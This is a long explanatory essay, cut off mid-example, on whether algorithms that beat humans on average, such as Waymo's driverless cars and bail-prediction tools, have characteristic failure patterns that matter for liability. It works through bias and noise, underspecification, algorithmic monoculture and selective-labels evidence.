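# Algorithmic decisions that are better than human ones on average: their characteristic weaknesses, and why the average does not settle liability

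## What is being compared, and the terms the comparison needs

According to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, its taxis had driven 271 million miles without a human at the wheel by June 2026, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its entire fleet of 4,488 cars, partly because some had driven into closed freeway lanes (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

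Algorithmic decision-making means letting a computed rule make or recommend a decision about a person or a situation. Waymo's software is one example. Banks also use such rules to screen loan applicants, hospitals to read scans, and American judges to estimate whether a defendant will turn up for trial. In several of these fields, the rule now makes fewer errors than people over a whole set of cases, which is what average superiority means. The same systems also fail in ways that people seldom do, and when a failure injures someone, a court or an insurer has to decide who pays. How much a good average should count in that decision is disputed, and following the dispute requires a few terms from statistics and law.

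### Kinds of system

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, treats an algorithm as roughly a computer program and a decision as the program's output. These definitions are broad enough to cover very different things.

The simplest kind of algorithm is a rule that people write by hand, such as an instruction to refuse benefits to anyone whose income is above a limit. In the 1970s and 1980s researchers extended the idea to "expert systems", which encoded specialists' knowledge as long chains of rules. This was slow and expensive, and the rules fitted the world badly. For example, a rule had to classify a person as either old or not old, although people age gradually. However, anyone who gets a wrong answer can, with patience, find the rule that caused it.

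A statistical score multiplies each of a handful of facts about a case by a weight and adds up the results to produce a number, such as the chance that a defendant will miss a court date. The economists Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, describe three tools from American criminal justice whose weights come from different sources. COMPAS, a commercial predictor of reoffending, seems to rest largely on its makers' judgements about what matters. The Public Safety Assessment, which many courts use before trial, takes its weights from logistic regression, a standard way of fitting the probability of a yes-or-no outcome to past cases. A tool that Ludwig and Mullainathan helped build for New York City found its pattern by machine learning, then presented it to the judge as a simple weighted sum. The last two are learned systems, meaning that their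 rules came from data, while COMPAS, on this account, mostly is not.

According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a supervised system learns a pattern from examples that people have paired with the right answer, such as scans with diagnoses, and applies it to new cases. Deep learning does this with a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple arithmetic whose settings the training procedure adjusts. Engineers once chose which features of a raw image matter, but the network learns them in training. Nobody writes the resulting rule or can simply read it off the settings. This is the usual source of opacity, which means that people cannot know or check the reasons for an output.

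A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. It has a wider range of uses than the other systems here. A court-date score makes one kind of prediction, so one can count how often it is wrong. A language model will respond to questions about a tenancy dispute or a chest pain, though it was not built specifically for either, so its error rate has to be measured for a specified task.

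The boundaries between these kinds are unclear. Ludwig and Mullainathan regard even ordinary linear regression as a form of machine learning, while the European Commission excludes some systems that use regression from the legal definition of AI. The label helps determine which regulations a company must obey, but in a comparison with human decision-makers it matters much less than where the decision rule came from and whether anyone can inspect it.

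It also matters whether the system decides or advises. A spam filter decides, while a bank employee who looks at a computed credit rating and then grants or refuses a loan has taken advice, at least on paper. Zuiderveen Borgesius doubts that this difference always holds in practice, because staff may lack the time or skill to disagree, or may find it comfortable to leave the responsibility to the computer. The tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong is called automation bias. The EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal commentary, describes how the EU's Court of Justice came to treat a credit agency's score as such a decision, because lenders relied on it so heavily that a poor score nearly always meant refusal.

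When an algorithm advises a judge, whether it is more accurate than the judge and whether judges decide better with it are separate questions that need separate evidence. Ludwig and Mullainathan observe that an algorithm draws on far more past cases than any judge has seen, while the judge often has facts about the present case that the algorithm lacks. A score may beat the judge's unaided predictions and still not improve actual decisions, because the judge ignores it, overrides it in the wrong cases, or follows it when the extra facts should have prevailed.

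### What "better on average" requires

Any claim that an algorithm decides better than humans on average needs a set of cases, a measure of error, a human benchmark and a weight for each kind of mistake. People who make such claims often state only the measure.

The human crash rate in Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes, so the 82% figure is evidence about city streets and hardly any evidence about freeways. A system's record holds for cases like those in the record. If the cases it now handles differ from those it was built on, which is called distribution shift, an accurate figure can become useless.

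The measure has to count the same thing for humans and algorithms. Human drivers fail to report around half of their crashes to the police, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the American road-safety institute IIHS, while driverless-car companies have strong reasons to report everything. Comparing raw reports would therefore make human drivers look safer than they are. The measure also has to capture the purpose of the decision. Ludwig and Mullainathan give the example of sentencing, where judges consider remorse and personal blame as well as the risk of another crime. A tool that predicts only rearrest could do so better than a judge and still recommend worse sentences. The comparison is fairer for pretrial decisions, where the judge's legal task is mostly prediction.

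The human benchmark is the human error or harm rate with which one compares the system, and there are several candidates. Coglianese, in *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, a report on American public administration, argues that a machine should be compared with the human process as it exists, including people's tiredness and prejudice, rather than with an ideal decider. That is right if the question is whether to replace the present process, but it leaves open which humans to count. The average for drivers includes careful people, drunk people and people looking at their phones. A competent professional would be a higher standard, and the best expert higher still. Waymo compares its crash rates with those of all drivers in the same areas, and has separately tested its collision avoidance against a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger. It has no crash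 rate for such drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive while unimpaired and attentive, and it knows of no adequate public data for human taxi drivers. The average person is often the benchmark because that is the person for whom statistics are available.

The comparison also needs weights for different kinds of error, because most of these decisions can go wrong in two ways. A miss is a failure to spot something that is there, and a false alarm is a warning about something that is not. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people have a scan, 100 of them have a tumour, and a doctor and a system each read every scan.

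| | Misses (of 100 ill) | False alarms (of 900 well) | Cost if all errors count the same | Cost if a miss counts as 4 false alarms | Cost if a miss counts as 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 20 | 90 | 110 | 170 | 290 |
| System | 30 | 50 | 80 | 170 | 350 |

If all errors count equally, the system does better, with 80 errors to the doctor's 110. Let *w* be the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. The doctor's weighted total is then 20*w* + 90 and the system's is 30*w* + 50. The totals are equal when *w* is 4, and the doctor does better when *w* is higher. The value of *w* depends on how bad a late diagnosis is compared with a needless biopsy. The scans can't settle that, and patients, doctors and hospital accountants may well disagree about it.

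A change in the mix of cases can also reverse the result. If half of the 1,000 people were ill and both error rates stayed the same, the doctor would make 150 errors and the system about 178, so the doctor would do better even with equal weights.

A system with both fewer misses and fewer false alarms is better however the two errors are weighted. Most systems produce a score and raise the alarm when it passes a threshold, so the builder can lower the threshold to get fewer misses at the expense of more false alarms. If the system in the table could get below 20 misses before its false alarms reached 90, it would make fewer of both errors than the doctor. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that for court tools, sometimes a government agency chooses the threshold, sometimes the builders alone do, and sometimes the two choose it together. They rightly call this choice a normative judgement.

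### Characteristic weaknesses

Two decision-makers can make the same number of errors but be wrong about entirely different things. A characteristic weakness is a pattern of failure that differs from the human pattern. A system can have one whether it is worse than people or much better.

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in their security essay *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argued that human errors cluster. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get the next one wrong, will do worse when tired, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. They held that a language model's errors fall more evenly across subjects and come with the same confidence as its correct answers. The essay gives examples but no measurements, and its details may be out of date because it concerns models from early 2025 or before. Schneier and Sanders also conceded that the two kinds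 of error overlap somewhat, since a small change of wording can alter a model's answer, and pollsters know it can alter a person's too.

Their observation about safeguards is the more durable one. Hospitals mark the limb before surgery and count the instruments afterwards because people have learned how surgeons go wrong. A check that suits human error may miss machine error altogether. The timing of failures can also differ. A driver's tiredness affects one car, whereas a software fault is present in every car that runs the software. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, seven of its cars entered freeway lanes under construction on a single day in May. Errors that many decisions share because they come from the same or similar systems are called correlated errors, and an average over a year conceals them.

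### Negligence, strict liability and defect

Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The injured person normally has to prove both the carelessness and that it caused the injury. The standard is the care a reasonable person would take in the same position or, for a doctor, the care a competent member of the profession would take. American judges sometimes express this as a calculation. If a precaution costs $100 and would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 million loss, an expected loss of $1,000, then omitting it was careless. The reasonable driver is sober and awake, so this standard is stricter than the average of all drivers, and a car that beats the average may still fall short of it. Courts also look at the particular act, so thirty years of clean driving do not excuse running a red light. A machine cannot be negligent in law, so courts examine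 the conduct of the people who built, tested or deployed it.

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness. The traditional examples are keepers of wild animals and people who blast rock with explosives, who are liable even if they took every sensible precaution. The injured person must still show that the animal or the blast caused the injury, and the defendant may have some defences, such as the victim's own conduct.

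A defect is a flaw that makes a producer liable for harm its product causes. American courts distinguish manufacturing defects, where an item departs from its design, from design defects and failures to warn. To prove a design defect, the injured person often has to show that a safer design was feasible. Under European law, a product is defective if it does not offer the safety that people are entitled to expect. Lawyers usually classify all of this as strict liability, although comparing designs looks a lot like judging whether the producer took reasonable care. The American categories fit software poorly because every copy is alike, so a fault is rarely confined to one item. The word "defect" has a separate meaning in recall law. Waymo's filing with NHTSA lists the defect as present in 100% of the recalled cars, but a recall does not require that anyone was injured, and it does not decide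 any claim for damages.

### Kinds of evidence

Theory can explain why a consistent rule should beat inconsistent people, given certain assumptions. The cheapest way to investigate whether a particular system meets those assumptions is to run it on decisions that people have already made. That gives thousands of cases, but some outcomes are missing. If a judge jailed a defendant, for example, nobody can observe whether that defendant would have fled. This is the problem of selective labels. Randomised trials largely avoid it by using chance to choose which cases get the system's help, so that any difference in results beyond chance variation comes from the system. But trials are slow, and few are large enough to catch a rare failure.

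Records from actual service, like Waymo's, cover far more cases than a trial and count real injuries, but nobody assigned the journeys at random, so the comparison depends heavily on the human benchmark. In stress tests, researchers alter cases or pick unusual ones to make a system fail, which can show that a weakness exists but not how often it occurs in ordinary use. Tests of explanations check the reasons a system gives against what actually changes its output, and are relevant to whether an injured person could ever find out what went wrong. Court rulings, statutes and experiments with mock jurors are evidence of how people assign blame when the machine has a good record. How they ought to assign it is also a question of principle, which the evidence can narrow but not settle.

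## Theory: why a consistent rule can win on average, and what the average conceals

People who judge the same case separately usually give different answers. A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, and this consistency can make it more accurate than the people even when it is wrong in a way that they, taken together, are not. (Language models are a partial exception, because most of them produce their text with some randomness.)

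### The error equation

Suppose a group of insurance assessors estimates the cost of repairing a damaged house, and the true cost is *t*. Each assessor's error *e* is the estimate minus *t*. The bias *b* is the average of these errors. What remains of an error after subtracting the bias, *d* = *e* − *b*, is that assessor's departure from the group, and the departures average zero. The noise *s* is their standard deviation, so the average of *d*² is *s*². Squaring one assessor's error gives

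*e*² = (*b* + *d*)² = *b*² + 2*bd* + *d*²

When one averages this over all the assessors, the middle term disappears, because *b* is the same for everyone and *d* averages zero. Therefore

mean squared error = *b*² + *s*² = bias² + noise²

Suppose the assessors have no bias and a spread of 10, in thousands of dollars. Their mean squared error is 0 + 100 = 100. A rule that always comes out 6 too high has a mean squared error of 36 + 0 = 36. The rule is far more accurate on this measure, although it is never right and the assessors are right on average. Its constant error would have to reach 10 before it did as badly as they do. Averaging three independent estimates would reduce the assessors' mean squared error to 100/3, or about 33, slightly below the rule's. But in most of the decisions at issue here, one judge, doctor or driver decides alone.

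Squared error is only one way to measure accuracy. It treats an error of 20 as four times as bad as an error of 10, and treats overestimates and underestimates of the same size as equally bad. If any estimate within 5 of the true cost counts as correct, and the assessors' errors follow a bell curve, then the assessors are correct about 38% of the time and the rule is never correct.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote the book *Noise* with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, called the equation trivial but extremely important in an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. They define noise as unwanted variability. At one insurance company, executives expected their underwriters' judgements of the same case to vary by about 10%, but the real figure was about 55%. An organisation can measure noise without knowing the right answers, by giving the same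 realistic cases to everyone who does the job and seeing how much their judgements vary. Kahneman suspected that noise is often a larger source of error than bias, but this was an impression formed over six or seven years of work, not a measured result. Some variability is useful, since nobody wants every film reviewer to agree, and a team of specialists benefits when its members notice different things.

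A rule removes noise, but whether it also removes bias depends on how it was made. Sunstein (2022) argued in *Governing by Algorithm?* that algorithms can reduce cognitive biases because they use statistical predictors where people use mental shortcuts, but that they can also encode discrimination through their inputs or the outcome they predict. The error equation can miss discrimination in the outcome, because it uses the recorded outcome in place of *t*. If the police arrest one group more often than another for the same conduct, a rule that predicts arrests perfectly has no measured bias.

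### Why crude rules beat experts

The evidence that simple rules can outdo experts is older than most machine learning. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) reviewed 25 years of it. A linear model is a weighted sum, like many court scores. Dawes called a model proper if its weights are the ones that best fit past outcomes, and improper if they come from anywhere else, such as guesswork.

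One way to build an improper model is to copy an expert. The researcher finds the weights that best reproduce a judge's own predictions, then uses the weighted sum in place of the judge. The researcher uses no data on real outcomes, so everything in the model comes from the judge. Yet in a study of 80 University of Illinois students who predicted other students' first-year grades, the model of each student predicted better than that student did.

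The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome in five studies that Dawes summarised, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For the "random weights" column, Dawes and Corrigan generated 10,000 models per study, fixing in advance whether each fact should count for or against and drawing the sizes of the weights at random.

| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
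|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| First-year grades, by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| The same grades, by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later staff ratings of graduate students, by an admissions committee | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses by a formula | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

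The models predict better than the judges they are based on because they leave out the judges' noise. A judge's predictions combine a policy, such as giving most weight to test scores, with variation unrelated to it, and the model keeps only the policy. If half the variance in a judge's predictions is noise, their correlation with the outcome is the policy's correlation multiplied by √½, or about 0.71. A policy that correlates .50 with the outcome then yields predictions that correlate only .35.

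The result for random weights reflects worse on the experts. If a judge's weights captured knowledge gained from experience, copying them should predict better than choosing weights at random, and on the whole it did not. The exact weights matter little as long as each fact counts in the right direction. For example, when *X* and *Y* are unrelated, *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* still correlate at .80.

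Dawes still saw a role for experts. People are good at knowing which facts matter and at coding them so that a higher value of each consistently points toward the same outcome, but they are bad at combining the facts. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymph system, coded what they saw, and rated the overall severity. A regression on the coded features predicted how long the patients lived, but the doctors' severity ratings did not.

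How the facts are coded can determine whether a person or a model predicts better. Dawes knew of only one published case in which people outperformed models of their own judgments: 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt and were correct 74% of the time, against 72% for their models. When another researcher rescaled some skewed financial ratios and refitted the models, 72% of the models outperformed their officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone was correct 80% of the time and outperformed 31 of the 43 officers.

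These results have two limits that matter for modern systems. Dawes's claim covers only cases where the person and the model have the same recorded facts, which judges and algorithms often do not. Even the better predictions also mostly had low correlations with the outcomes. One dean dismissed an improvement from about .2 to about .4 by saying that twice nothing is nothing. Dawes correctly replied that explaining 16% of the variation is better than explaining 4%, but a rule that explains 16% can be clearly better than the experts and still wrong about a great many people.

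Dawes mentions in passing that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a diagnostic formula because it made obvious errors, even though it had outperformed clinicians. Dawes considered this misplaced resistance, and was right about the averages, since no one had produced a clinician who did better. But the staff had noticed that the formula went wrong in cases they would have gotten right, which an average cannot show.

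### The mix of cases

The error equation describes repeated judgements of one case. Over many cases, the mean squared error is the average of each case's bias² + noise². A fixed rule has no noise, but its bias can be tiny for most cases and enormous for a few. How well it does overall therefore depends on how often those few cases occur.

Suppose, with invented figures, that people err on 10% of ordinary cases and 15% of unusual ones, while a system errs on 4% of ordinary cases and 60% of unusual ones. If a fraction *q* of all cases is unusual, the error rates in per cent are

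people: 10 + 5*q*  system: 4 + 56*q*

With 5% unusual cases, the system errs 6.8% of the time and people 10.25%. With 20%, the system errs 15.2% of the time and people 11%. The error rates are equal when the share of unusual cases, *q*, satisfies 6 = 51*q*, which is at about 11.8%. Only the mix of cases changes between these figures, while the system and the people remain as accurate as before on each kind of case. Even at 5%, where the system makes fewer errors overall, unusual cases account for 30 of its 68 errors per thousand decisions.

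A builder who tests the system on past cases at the 5% mix will correctly report 6.8% against 10.25%. Those figures stop being a guide when the mix changes, which is one form of distribution shift. The mix can change because the system moves to a new city or hospital, or because staff start sending it the cases they find hard. In the other form, cases arrive of a kind that the test did not contain. If a kind of case comes up once in 10,000, a random test set of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing no example of it.

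Excellent results on past data do not guarantee that a system has learned what makes the answers right, or that it will cope with unfamiliar cases. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) explains why. Engineers usually judge a model by its score on held-out data, meaning past cases kept back from training. A training procedure is underspecified if it could produce many different models that score equally well on those cases. Which model it produces then depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers from which training starts.

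The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a textbook model of an epidemic. Let *β* be the rate at which one infected person passes on the disease at the start, and *D* the number of days a person stays infectious. In the first weeks, infections grow at the rate *β* − 1/*D*, and early records can be used to estimate only that difference. For example, *β* = 0.7 with *D* = 2 and *β* = 0.3 with *D* = 10 both give growth of 0.2 a day, so they fit the early records equally well. But by the standard formula, just under 5% of the population is infected at once at the peak with the first pair, and 30% with the second. They found pairs whose peaks were orders of magnitude apart, and the starting guess for *D* determined which pair the fitting procedure returned.

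The team found the same thing with neural networks when it trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed. On ordinary held-out photographs the copies had nearly the same accuracy, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs was almost no help in predicting its score on the pixelated ones. A larger network with a much bigger training set scored 55.5% on the pixelated images, but its copies still differed about eight times as much there as on the ordinary photographs.

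Ten copies of a system for detecting diabetic eye disease performed alike on photographs from the four types of camera in the training data. On a fifth type, which was not in the training data, their performance varied more than the smaller sample could easily explain. Two of the copies gave about equally reliable probabilities on the four familiar cameras but behaved quite differently on the fifth. A hospital that had tested them only on the familiar cameras would have had no reason to prefer either.

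Underspecification differs from the better-known problem of a misleading clue in the training data. One skin-cancer model, for example, relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Such a clue misleads every copy in the same way, and an engineer who finds it can look for data without it. With underspecification, several rules fit the training data equally well, so identically trained copies can fail in different ways, and good past results don't show which ones will fail.

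These networks date from 2020, and today's are much more capable, so the accuracy figures are out of date. But the argument requires only a model flexible enough to fit past data in several ways, and modern networks are more flexible. Builders can test the copies under the conditions they expect, as D'Amour and colleagues recommend, and reject those that fail, but these tests cover only conditions someone has thought of.

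### Errors that many decisions share

Averages also leave out how errors cluster. If a thousand clerks each process one claim a day, and each errs 1% of the time independently of the others, they make about 10 errors a day, usually between 4 and 16, and have an error-free day about once in 23,000 days. Now suppose one rule processes all the claims, each day's claims are of one type, and the rule has a 1% chance of being wrong about that type. The rule also averages 10 errors a day, but it makes none on 99 days in 100 and a thousand on the remaining day.

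The difference matters to anyone who has to deal with the errors, because an appeals desk that can handle 10 complaints a day can't handle a thousand. It also matters to anyone judging the rule by its record, because a rule like this has a 37% chance of making no mistakes in its first 100 days, even though its true error rate equals the clerks'.

Real systems lie between these extremes. If any two of *n* decisions have errors with correlation *ρ*, and each decision goes wrong with probability *p*, the variance of the number of errors is

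*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

For the independent clerks, *ρ* is 0 and the standard deviation is about 3. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to about 32. Errors are correlated when copies of one program make the decisions, as with the Waymo cars in the closed freeway lanes, but different companies' language models also tend to make some of the same mistakes.

Computer scientists call reliance on one algorithm across a field "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with farms that plant a single crop. The usual worry is a sudden shock, like a disease that kills the crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that monoculture can do harm without any shock.

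In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms but which neither can see. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm. The human evaluators make mistakes independently of each other, while the algorithm is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then pick in random order, each taking the highest candidate left on its list, and every candidate accepts.

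The theorem assumes that the firm picking second does better with an independent ranking than with a copy of its rival's, if the two rankings are equally accurate. It also assumes that the second firm does better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate, because the first firm then leaves better people behind. Under these assumptions, for any level of human accuracy there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm will choose whatever its rival does, even though the two firms would hire better people in total if both kept their human evaluators.

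The proof is short. Write F for the expected value of the person hired by the firm that picks first, with a subscript A or H for algorithm or human. Write S for the firm that picks second, with two subscripts, the rival's method and then its own. Start with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the humans. A firm whose rival uses it would rather use its own evaluator, because S_AH is greater than S_AA. Now improve the algorithm until the firm no longer cares which it uses, so that

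F_A + S_AA = F_H + S_AH

The left side is also the total value of the two hires when both firms use the algorithm. If both used humans, the total would be F_H + S_HH, which is larger because S_HH is greater than S_AH when the algorithm is the better ranker. If the algorithm then improves very slightly, each firm strictly prefers it, but the total is still lower than it was with humans.

So firms can make worse decisions overall even when the algorithm they share is more accurate for each of them, but this result covers a narrow range of cases. When the algorithm is far more accurate than people, both firms gain from sharing it. In a worked example with three candidates the loss was about 4%, and in another with three firms the average hire was worth .551 instead of .552. The assumptions also fail for some kinds of ranking error. Under one standard model of ranking, sharing an algorithm does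 no harm, and in a simulation with 15 candidates and one type of noise it helped.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) allows any number of firms and any number of shared or private sources of advice. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg wrote the earlier paper.) It proves that when every firm chooses selfishly, the total value of the hires is at least half of what the best possible arrangement would give. The proof compares each firm's hire in the selfish outcome with its hire in the best arrangement. If firms that picked earlier have taken at least half of the value of those best hires, the selfish outcome already includes that half. Otherwise, more than half is still available, and firms would switch methods to get it, which contradicts the assumption that no firm gains by switching.

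They call this answer "rather reassuring". It is reassuring compared with having no limit, but a limit of one half would still permit a large loss. The proof also requires that each source of advice be more likely than not to rank any two candidates correctly. The guarantee weakens as advice departs further from that condition, and it disappears if the departure is unrestricted. A shared algorithm with a systematic prejudice against some candidates violates the condition.

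### People whom one system rejects everywhere

Monoculture can make a person much more likely to be rejected everywhere, even if every employer's error rate stays the same. Suppose each of ten employers wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, a qualified person who applies to all ten has a one in ten billion chance of ten rejections. If all ten use the same tool and it scores a person the same way each time, the chance is 10%.

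*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) lists Kathleen Creel, a philosopher, and Deborah Hellman, a law professor, among the writers who have warned about monoculture. Creel and Hellman hold that a single arbitrary rejection does not normally wrong anyone. An employer who uses a silly test is inefficient, but does not owe applicants an efficient search for staff. However, when the same test shuts someone out of much of the job or credit market, the exclusion needs a justification, and a test that fails even at its own purpose has none. A test that works may not have a sufficient one either. They propose breaking up the uniformity instead of trying to remove every arbitrary feature. If training can produce several models of about equal accuracy, a firm can pick one at random for each decision, at little or no cost. This uses underspecification, since models with similar overall scores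 produce different decisions about individuals.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* doubts that monoculture raises the risk of this kind of exclusion, and finds the informational advantage of using varied algorithms a more compelling objection to it. For example, if every bank refuses the same people, nobody finds out whether they would have repaid. When banks use different rules, one may lend to people another refused and see whether they repay.

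The hiring data so far only partly support the warning. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined applications that went through pymetrics, a company that scores candidates on how they play a set of games. Different employers shared 42 of its models, and 142 pairs of employers had at least one model in common. But very few applicants applied to two employers with the same model, so the direct effect was small. Among people who submitted four applications, 10% were rejected every time. Since applicants could take the games only once every 330 days, each person used the same results for every application, and similar models scored those results similarly. The 10% includes people whom four independent, competent interviewers would also have rejected, so it doesn't measure how many people were harmed.

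### Shared human errors, and correcting a shared rule

Treating the clerks' errors as independent was a simplification. Real clerks read the same manual and absorb the same prejudices, so their errors are correlated too. According to *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023), one reason an algorithm outperformed American judges in bail decisions is that judges as a whole, not just the strict ones, did badly with the riskiest defendants because of "Current Offense Bias", a tendency to give too much weight to the present charge. A defendant who looks safe to one judge because the charge is minor will look safe to most of the others. The relevant comparison is therefore between the correlation among the algorithm's errors and the correlation among human errors, neither of which is zero.

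A shared rule is also much easier to correct than a group of people, because one change fixes every copy. In the United States, guidelines introduced in the 1980s narrowed the differences between judges' sentences until 2005, when the guidelines became advisory. Kahneman told Nesterak that the differences then returned to roughly their old level and that the judges were happier.

This is a good argument, but it assumes that someone finds the fault and that the repair changes nothing else. If everyone uses one system, there may be no differing decision to make anyone suspect a fault. D'Amour and colleagues' results also suggest that retraining a network to fix one fault may change its behaviour on other unusual cases while its test score stays the same. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, advise officials to decide case by case and to ask whether a task meets the basic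 conditions for machine learning. This advice suits correlated errors well, because how quickly an agency can notice and repair a shared mistake varies greatly between tasks.

### Who gets hurt

Suppose human drivers would injure 100 people in a city over a certain distance, and a driverless fleet injures 18 over the same distance, which is the 82% reduction that Waymo reports. Anywhere from 0 to 18 of the people the fleet injured could have been safe with human drivers. If all 18 would have been injured anyway, the fleet spared 82 people and injured no one new, but if only 10 would have been, it spared 90 and injured 8 who would otherwise have been safe.

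Nobody can determine which number is right, because the same journey can't be run twice with different drivers. A randomised trial doesn't help, because it gives two accident rates, not two outcomes for the same person. The type of accident gives some indication. If the fleet prevents the crashes that drink and distraction cause, but causes a few that attentive people almost never have, then most of its victims are probably people whom human drivers would not have hurt. The more a system's weaknesses differ from human ones, the smaller the overlap between its victims and those of human drivers is likely to be.

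Courts and legislatures have to decide whether the eight newly injured people have a special claim, but there is one theoretical argument against it. Nobody knows in advance who the eight will be. If the fleet lowers the risk for each of a million residents from 100 in a million to 18 in a million, all of them, including the eight, had good reason to prefer it.

The argument depends on the risk falling for everyone, which a lower average does not guarantee. Suppose the cars detect 10,000 of the million residents poorly, perhaps because these residents use an unusual kind of wheelchair. With human drivers, 1 of them and 99 of the other residents are injured. With the fleet, 8 of them and 10 of the others are. The total is still 18, but the small group's risk is eight times as high as it was, so its members had good reason to refuse.

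D'Amour and colleagues found a hint of this in medicine. They trained ten copies of a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs, again changing only the random starting point. Accuracy varied more from copy to copy within some skin types than overall. For one of the darker types, which made up about a fifth of the test images, the variation was larger than chance would easily produce (p = 0.03), though the team described the analysis as exploratory. Some copies would have served those patients noticeably worse than others, and a clinic could not have identified those copies from the overall score.

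## Comparisons on past decisions

Researchers usually test a system against human decision-makers on past cases. They collect people's decisions, the information on file at the time, and what happened afterwards. They fit a rule to some of the cases, apply it to the rest, and count how often the rule and the people were right. This works only if someone recorded the outcome of every case, whichever way the person decided, and if that outcome is what the decision was about, but both conditions often fail.

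### The early studies

The psychologist Paul Meehl made the comparison famous in 1954 with the book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared clinicians' forecasts with those of simple formulas. Few studies existed then, but in a 1996 preface, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that the many later ones had overwhelmingly come out the same way. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies on subjects that included medical diagnosis and success at college. The formula was clearly more accurate in a little under half of them, about as many showed no clear difference, and people were clearly more accurate in 8.

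Studies of past decisions show that rules seldom do worse than people, which is a weaker claim than that they usually do better. When the two do equally well, the rule is still preferable if it costs less. These studies also don't cover a random sample of decisions, since researchers can only study fields where somebody recorded the outcome.

The evidence from medicine alone is less one-sided. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) compared diagnostic rules with doctors' judgement and attributed the differences mostly to different thresholds for calling a patient ill. A lower threshold misses fewer ill patients but wrongly flags more healthy ones, so counting only the misses makes a more cautious method look more skilled than it is.

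Human forecasts in the courts were poor. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a study in which judges in Essex County, New Jersey, wrote down in 1977 and 1978 how likely each of 960 defendants was to reoffend. The correlation between those forecasts and the defendants' records 20 years later was about 0.2, roughly the same as for the admissions committee's forecasts about graduate students in Dawes's table.

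### Bail in New York City

The best-known modern comparison is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and two co-authors, which studies bail decisions in New York City. Within a day or two of an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. State law required judges to consider the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court.

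The data covered arrests in the city from November 2008 to November 2013. Of nearly 1.5 million arrests, about 758,000 led to a decision on pretrial release. The team used boosted decision trees, a method that builds many small trees of yes-or-no questions, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. The inputs were facts that the judge also had at the hearing, such as the charge and the criminal record.

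The obstacle was selective labels, which *The Selective Labels Problem* also illustrates with bail. Researchers learn whether a defendant skips court only if the judge released that defendant. If the algorithm would release a man whom the judge jailed, he might not have behaved like released men with the same record, because the judge may have jailed him for something the file omits. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the evidence on algorithms in criminal courts, gives a gang tattoo and signs of remorse as examples. Some researchers still openly assume that defendants with the same record would behave alike. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac did this when they estimated that Virginia's judges would have imposed shorter sentences, with slightly more reoffending, if they had always followed a sentencing tool.

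Past data can test a rule that jails more people than the judges did, but not one that releases more. If the algorithm would jail a woman whom the judge released, her outcome is on record, and in jail she could not have missed her hearing. The bail team made use of this by drawing on differences between judges. Within a given courtroom and shift, defendants are assigned to judges almost at random, and the most lenient fifth of judges released defendants at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the least lenient fifth.

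An example with invented figures shows the method. Lenient judges and strict judges each see 1,000 similar defendants.

| Who decides | Released | Fail to return |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judges | 850 | 130 |
| Strict judges | 750 | 105 |
| Lenient judges, after which the algorithm jails the 100 it scores as riskiest | 750 | 80 |

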